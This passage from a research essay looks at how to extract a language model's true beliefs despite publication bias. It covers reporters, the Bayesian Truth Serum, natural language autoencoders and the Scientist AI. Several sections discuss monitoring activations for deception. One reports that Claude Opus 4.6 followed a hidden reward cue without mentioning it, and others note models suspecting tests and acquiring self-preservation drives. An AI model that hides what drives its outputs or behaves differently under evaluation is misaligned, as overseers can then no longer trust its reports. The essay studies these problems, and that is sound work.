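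Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a model can't get information that could never have entered its training data. Given a prompt for a registry page in a field without registries, the model has to predict a source it has never seen. It might still answer well by combining what it knows about the treatments with what it has learned about registries in other fields, but this requires the separate representation described earlier. Without that representation, it may write the published result in a registry's format.

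### Training a reporter on replications

Replications can give a reporter training labels that don't depend on the consensus in the literature. They serve the same purpose as labels from the vault's operator, who knows what happened and can mark a convincing video as false. A developer could collect findings that other researchers later tested, hide the outcomes from the model and train it to predict them.

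The four imaginary forecasters from the discussion of replication show what this training would reward. If 36 of 100 findings replicate, as before, giving every finding a 92% chance produces an average loss of 2.38 bits per finding. Giving every finding a 36% chance lowers the loss to 0.94 bits. Giving half of them 60% and the others 12% lowers it to 0.75 bits, if the findings in each half do replicate at those rates. Learning to doubt every finding equally therefore accounts for about 88% of the available improvement, and learning to tell the findings apart accounts for the rest.

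A reporter could therefore earn most of the reward without translating anything the predictor knows about a particular treatment. It might earn even the rest from features of the article that any careful reader can see. Christiano and colleagues' objection to the operator's labels applies here too, since the reporter may have learned to make the best inference a sceptic could draw from the article.

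Replicators also tend to choose findings that are prominent and cheap to test, and a reporter trained on laboratory psychology may not work for cancer drugs. Some replications go unpublished, so the labels also depend on which replications get published.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach using labels of different quality. During training, the developer tells the model how good the oversight behind each answer was, then asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. For a medical claim, the labels could come from people who had read only an abstract, people who had read the full paper and people who had also checked a registry. The developer would then ask for the verdict of someone who had seen every study. Nobody can supply that verdict for most treatments, so it would be hard to tell whether the model had extrapolated to the truth or to what an unusually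 careful sceptic would say.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards people for giving their real opinion when nobody can check it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

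$$\text{score for answer }k=\log_2\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $y_k$ is an average of everyone's predictions of that share (Prelec uses the geometric mean). People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose a survey asks researchers whether a treatment works and what share of respondents will say yes. Seventy per cent say yes, but the average prediction was 85%. "Yes" therefore scores −0.28 bits, while "no", which got 30% against a predicted 15%, scores one bit. The "surprisingly popular" rule would choose "no", against the majority. This can work because researchers who have seen an unpublished trial fail also know that most of their colleagues haven't.

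*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to language models, which often repeat popular misconceptions, such as the claim that Adam and Eve ate an apple (the Bible doesn't name the fruit). The method suits that error because some of the people who wrote the training text know the right answer and remark on the common mistake. The text has no such informed minority for an unpublished null result, and sampling one model a hundred times doesn't create one, since every sample draws on the same information.

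*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's rule as a training reward. It notes, following Prelec's own work, that honest answers lose their advantage when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. The first condition is a particular problem for a model that has read most of what people say about a question, because if it predicts the answers well, none of them is surprisingly popular. The paper also describes sampled answers that had collapsed onto one option while the predictions had not, so the rule still rewarded the answers. If the predictions averaged 80% for that option, for example, a unanimous answer would earn 0.32 bits whether it was right or wrong.

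### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also train a second model, a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about the first model's activations, instead of choosing better questions for the first model. *LatentQA* takes this approach, which comes close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. The main difficulty is finding training examples. Researchers can label an activation if they know what the first model has just read, but they have no list of the first model's beliefs about disputed treatments. A decoder trained on the cases they can label might again learn to give the answers that people would expect.

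Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such labels. Their method, developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

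$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Training from scratch was unstable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had led to each activation. At that stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

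Some of the resulting explanations describe information that affects the model's behaviour. In one test, the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the difference to adjust the model's activations, after which it gave odd numbers much more often. This is close to what a user would want for publication bias, a readable account of information the model uses but doesn't mention.

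Other claims in the explanations were false. The verbalizer often made up details of the text, such as the name of a historical source in a passage about Korean records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes or recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model believed. For those, they tested whether the explanations changed as expected when they changed the situation. For example, explanations from evaluations suggested more often than those from ordinary use that the model suspected a test.

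*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Suppose one internal state always occurs when the model doubts a heavily promoted drug. The verbalizer could write "strong published support for this drug", and the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the state of doubt. The reconstruction loss would be low even though the description is false, and a human would read the consensus instead of the model's doubt.

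*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this gap from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

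An explanation can also reflect the verbalizer's processing rather than the model's, a problem that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also raises. This matters especially for scientific claims, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model and so was trained on the same selective literature. If an activation clearly indicates a drug but only faintly indicates doubt about it, the verbalizer could fill in the rest from its training and report that the drug works.

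Longer training may not fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training went on, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the trend may depend on the models or on how researchers count errors. Chen proposes rewarding an explanation for describing the whole range of activations compatible with it, whereas the original method rewards only a single best reconstruction. In three families of open models, this change kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

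As with probes, even a perfect translation would carry over any bias in the belief. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim in an explanation faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it is grounded in the world.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these explanations to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, mostly to form hypotheses that they then checked by other methods. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so he considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Such monitors look for misbehaviour, and a broad theme such as deception may be enough to prompt an investigation. But telling a belief of 7% from one of 88% requires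 the kind of detail on which the explanations are weakest.

The simulated journals described earlier would make a good test, because the experimenter would know every treatment's true and published success rates. The verbalizer should start from a copy of the model made before training on the simulated articles. If the verbalizer then described a treatment as failing in most studies when 90% of the published results were positive, that description could not have come from its own memory of the literature.

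## Would marking claims apart from facts in the training data solve the problem?

Researchers use probes, prompts and decoders to try to extract beliefs from a finished model. Developers could instead rewrite the training documents so that a scientific claim appears as a plain fact only if somebody has established it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called the Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build it. Its main purpose is safety, because models that learn to imitate people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. But the design is also directly relevant to publication bias, since it trains a model to estimate what is true rather than what someone would write.

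### From article to record

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the source material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code, and proven results become plain statements, in what Bengio and colleagues call factual syntax. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, it would be true to record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though the FAQ's claim is false.

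Suppose an article reports a trial of an imaginary drug, Drug D. The system would handle it as follows:

1. Contextualization replaces the sentence "Drug D prevents migraines" with "The Harlow team wrote in Journal A in March 2024 that Drug D prevents migraines."
2. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that could account for this record. It must include the claim itself, "Drug D prevents migraines", as a hypothesis in factual syntax. It may add others, such as "Journal A rarely prints null results".
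3. The Predictor gives each hypothesis a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the records better.
4. A user enters "Drug D prevents migraines" in factual syntax and gets the probability that it does.

The user could ask whether Drug D works or whether the next article on it will report a success. Given three published trials, all positive, and the error rates and selection rule used earlier, the probability is 88% that the drug works and 93% that the next article reports a success. With an ordinary language model, the user has no reliable way to ask for the first probability.

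Contextualization should also help keep a model from believing a claim just because it is repeated often. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat them, whereas the Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who make them. Likewise, if twenty reviews repeat the Harlow team's conclusion, the single trial can explain all twenty.

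### A shared cause for many reports

A model trained on communication acts could learn only who tends to say what. Requiring the model to consider "X is true" as a hypothesis is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact about a drug can explain statements by many authors, while a model without such facts has to explain each statement separately. So they expect explanations that include the facts to be favored as the data grow.

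Small networks can make this kind of inference. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The training sequences consisted of groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three token sets the group used. When that probability is 0.8, one effect makes the matching cause 80% likely, two effects that agree make it 94% likely, and two that disagree leave it at 50%.

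For one set of tokens, the researchers never trained the networks to predict the cause after seeing both effects. The networks still did far better than a random baseline on this task, although their error was about ten times their overall average. When the researchers altered the networks' internal estimates of the cause, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule implies.

This is encouraging for the proposal, but the task was easier in two ways. First, the cause appeared as a token throughout training, whereas no document directly shows a model whether Drug D works. Second, both effects always appeared, whatever their values, whereas a literature that drops null results is more like a set of sequences with some of the effects missing.

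Fifty positive articles about a useless drug also have a shared cause, which is that the failed trials went unpublished. One selection rule could account for thousands of articles about thousands of drugs, so the argument from compact explanation may favour finding it. But the Explainer only has to include claims that its sources make, and an article about a drug trial seldom mentions how many failed trials went unpublished. Papers such as Franco and colleagues' do discuss selection, so the hypothesis would come up when the Explainer handles those papers, but not necessarily when it handles articles about Drug D.

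### Where selection enters the mathematics

In the formal framework, every statement $s$ has a variable $v_s$ that equals 1 if the statement is true. Each record also has a selection variable $X_i$, which identifies the statement that entered the dataset in position $i$. The dataset and the Predictor's training target are

$$D_n=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\left(X_i=x_i\;\wedge\;v_{x_i}=1\right),\qquad P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n)$$

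Here $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data, and $P_n$ is the posterior, the probabilities after updating on the dataset. An ideal reader therefore takes into account both that each record is true and that it, rather than some other record, reached the dataset.

The selection variables can greatly change the odds even when the reports are identical. If someone names three trials of Drug D in advance and then finds a published positive report of each, the face-value odds of 4,096 to 1 are correct. The corrected odds of about 7 to 1 apply if the three reports are instead drawn at random from the published articles on Drug D.

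Bengio and colleagues describe the selection variables as causally exogenous, which means that their causal models contain no equation for how a statement enters the dataset. The models can still contain an equation for publication, because "Journal A printed the Harlow trial" is an ordinary statement about the world, and the trial's result can be one of its causes. The framework can therefore keep the facts and the journal's selection rule in separate equations. However, it describes an ideal posterior, and a network could approximate those probabilities without representing the facts and the rule separately.

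The framework also places two conditions on the data. One is that the dataset must become fully informative as it grows:

$$I(D_n;W)\to I(\mathcal O;W)$$

The function $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, $W$ is the causal model of the world, and $\mathcal O$ is the set of observable variables. The other condition is that nobody has chosen the data to make the deployed system have some particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such curation would be difficult and unlikely to happen by accident, and they do not analyze deliberate attacks.

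Publication bias can satisfy both conditions. Researchers who abandon a null result are usually not trying to influence an AI system. $\mathcal O$ contains only observations that have some chance of entering the dataset, and what follows from them. A result that nobody recorded may fall outside $\mathcal O$, so a dataset could become fully informative in this sense and still be compatible with several selection rules.

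### The study that left no record

The literature in which 92% of results are positive could have arisen with or without selective journals. Marking its articles as communication acts doesn't show which explanation is right, so the Predictor's ideal answer depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. If the explanation with selective journals takes ten more bits to describe, such a prior favours the other by 1,024 to 1, and no number of these articles will change that. Evidence from registries, effect sizes or replications could, but contextualization doesn't provide it.

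The framework's accuracy guarantee does not help here, because it compares the Predictor with the ideal posterior rather than with the world. Bengio and colleagues want it to become rare for the Predictor to give a claim a high probability when the posterior does not. At one setting of their definition, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%. If a poor prior leads the posterior to give a 99.9% probability that a useless drug works, a Predictor that gives the same probability passes. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

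Marking a claim's source does help when the source itself selects which results to publish. A reader who learns from Journal A's other articles how selective it is should revise their belief in Drug D, which would be hard to do without knowing that the claim about the drug came from Journal A.

But selection may happen before a paper reaches a journal. In the TESS data, it happened mainly when researchers decided what to write up. The journal's name would reveal little about that decision, though the name of the research team or funder might reveal more.

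Records in factual syntax can also be a biased sample. Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include observations from medical studies. If teams release measurements only from their successful trials, the sample is as skewed as it was before marking, even if every number is correct and correctly marked.

Putting conclusions in factual syntax would be riskier still. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and that conclusion is secure. But if developers gave Drug D's effectiveness the same status based on a one-sided literature, they would settle the question before training began. Bengio and colleagues reduce this danger by classifying the scientific theories people communicate as claims, even when those theories are the current consensus.

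Every observation in the framework is a true statement, so a missing study counts as evidence only if someone or something reports that it is missing. A developer could search for articles about every registered trial and add statements to the training data such as "A search of this database on 1 December 2026 found no article about trial 17." These statements are outputs of executed code, so they would qualify for factual syntax. In the earlier example, where seven of ten trials went unpublished, they would lower an ideal reader's belief from 88% to 7%. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this step, and it would work only in fields with registries.

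### Does factual syntax ask for the truth?

Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most training records would be communication acts, so a model might never learn to use factual syntax properly for subjects such as medicine. Bengio and colleagues reply that the required hypotheses give the model practice in every subject, because it must assign a probability to "Drug D prevents migraines" whenever someone makes that claim. Scientific measurements also train it directly.

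They add that a hypothesis gets its meaning from everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A hypothesis with some other hidden meaning should explain this material less well. They think this premise needs testing, and suggest comparing queries that differ only in syntax, especially in subjects where the model has seen mostly communication acts.

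In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said he could not completely rule out a drift in what these hypotheses mean. Publication bias suggests one way it could happen. "Drug D prevents migraines" might come to mean "specialists accept that Drug D prevents migraines". What specialists accept affects what they write more directly than the drug's effect does, and it would explain paraphrases and translations equally well. Measurements and failed replications could separate the two meanings, but a selective literature tends to lack those records.

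This drift would make the Predictor something like the reporter that simulates human answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language. The Predictor scores each reason, and those scores affect both its answer and its training loss, so reasons that don't support the answer should raise the loss. They accept that this only partly addresses the problem of latent knowledge, because the network could hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements.

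Bengio's talk describes a problem that would remain: in the worst case, the system would tell users only the truths that people could have deduced and withhold the rest. With enough data and computing power, though, its confident answers should still be right. This suits a safety filter, which can block an action whenever the system gives no confident answer. It is less useful for a question about Drug D, which the evidence may never settle. For uncertain matters, Bengio suggests asking whether the posterior probability lies in some range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer, but the answer describes the posterior, which depends on what the prior assumes about unpublished studies.

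### Experiments with source marks

The toy networks of Ravfogel and colleagues had to infer a text's reliability from its contents. Source marks remove that need, but a model still has to learn what the marks mean. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches this. The experiments mainly used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people.

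The researchers replaced the people's names with random strings, so a question might ask what "xyz" did for a living. Separate documents defined the strings, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the training questions, and definitions with the other never did.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings without any questions, so the tags were now the only clue to which definitions it should rely on. The model later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Over 20 runs, the difference was small but statistically significant. The training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so it did not show that the model was learning more from one than the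 other.

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, however, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This complicates the idea that it had learned to give more weight to the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain the result, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two training stages.

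Another test used imperfect tags. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, even though the training questions showed which were false. If the same happens with journals, a model could believe a respected journal's occasional mistake over a correct report from a source with a poor record.

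In these experiments, the definitions tagged "reliable" were also the ones that agreed with other training documents. If the published record is selective, a journal that prints null results will often disagree with the rest of the literature. A model might therefore learn to discount that journal, which could have corrected its beliefs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that common misunderstandings could mislead models by appearing consistent with other text.

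With the standard word order, their linear probe could not identify from the model's activations on a question which tag had accompanied the definition. The tag had affected how much the model learned from the definition, but the model apparently had not stored the tag with what it learned. A model like this could not lower its confidence in Drug D after learning that Journal A drops null results. The probe succeeded when the string came before the tag in the definition, so the format of a source mark may matter.

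Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who added a fixed string at the start of useful training documents. This improved the model's answers to questions about those documents. Usefulness depended on how often documents covered a subject, not on whether they were right. In both experiments, the marks signaled how much to learn from a document. Correcting for publication bias also requires a model to infer which documents are missing.

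### What a direct test would look like

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualization but not a finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. No published experiment seems to have tested the full proposal or whether contextualization reduces publication bias.

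Bengio and colleagues intend to train the Predictor from scratch, but they say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide useful evidence. This would allow a partial test before the full system is finished, and the simulated journals described earlier would suit it. An experimenter could train one model on the plain articles, a second on the same articles with source marks, and a third with source marks and the required hypotheses. Each model would then estimate the success rate of treatments that work in 30% of studies, although 90% of the published results are positive.

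If the corpus includes many journals, one of which publishes every result, the third model should come closest to 30%. A gap between the second and third models' estimates would show the effect of the required hypotheses. If the corpus has only one journal and records only whether each result was positive, none of the models should be able to infer the true rate.

The experimenter could then add a record for every unpublished study to the single-journal corpus. The models could not work out the 30% from these records alone, because some of the unpublished studies might have had positive results. The documents would also have to show that the journal prints every positive result.
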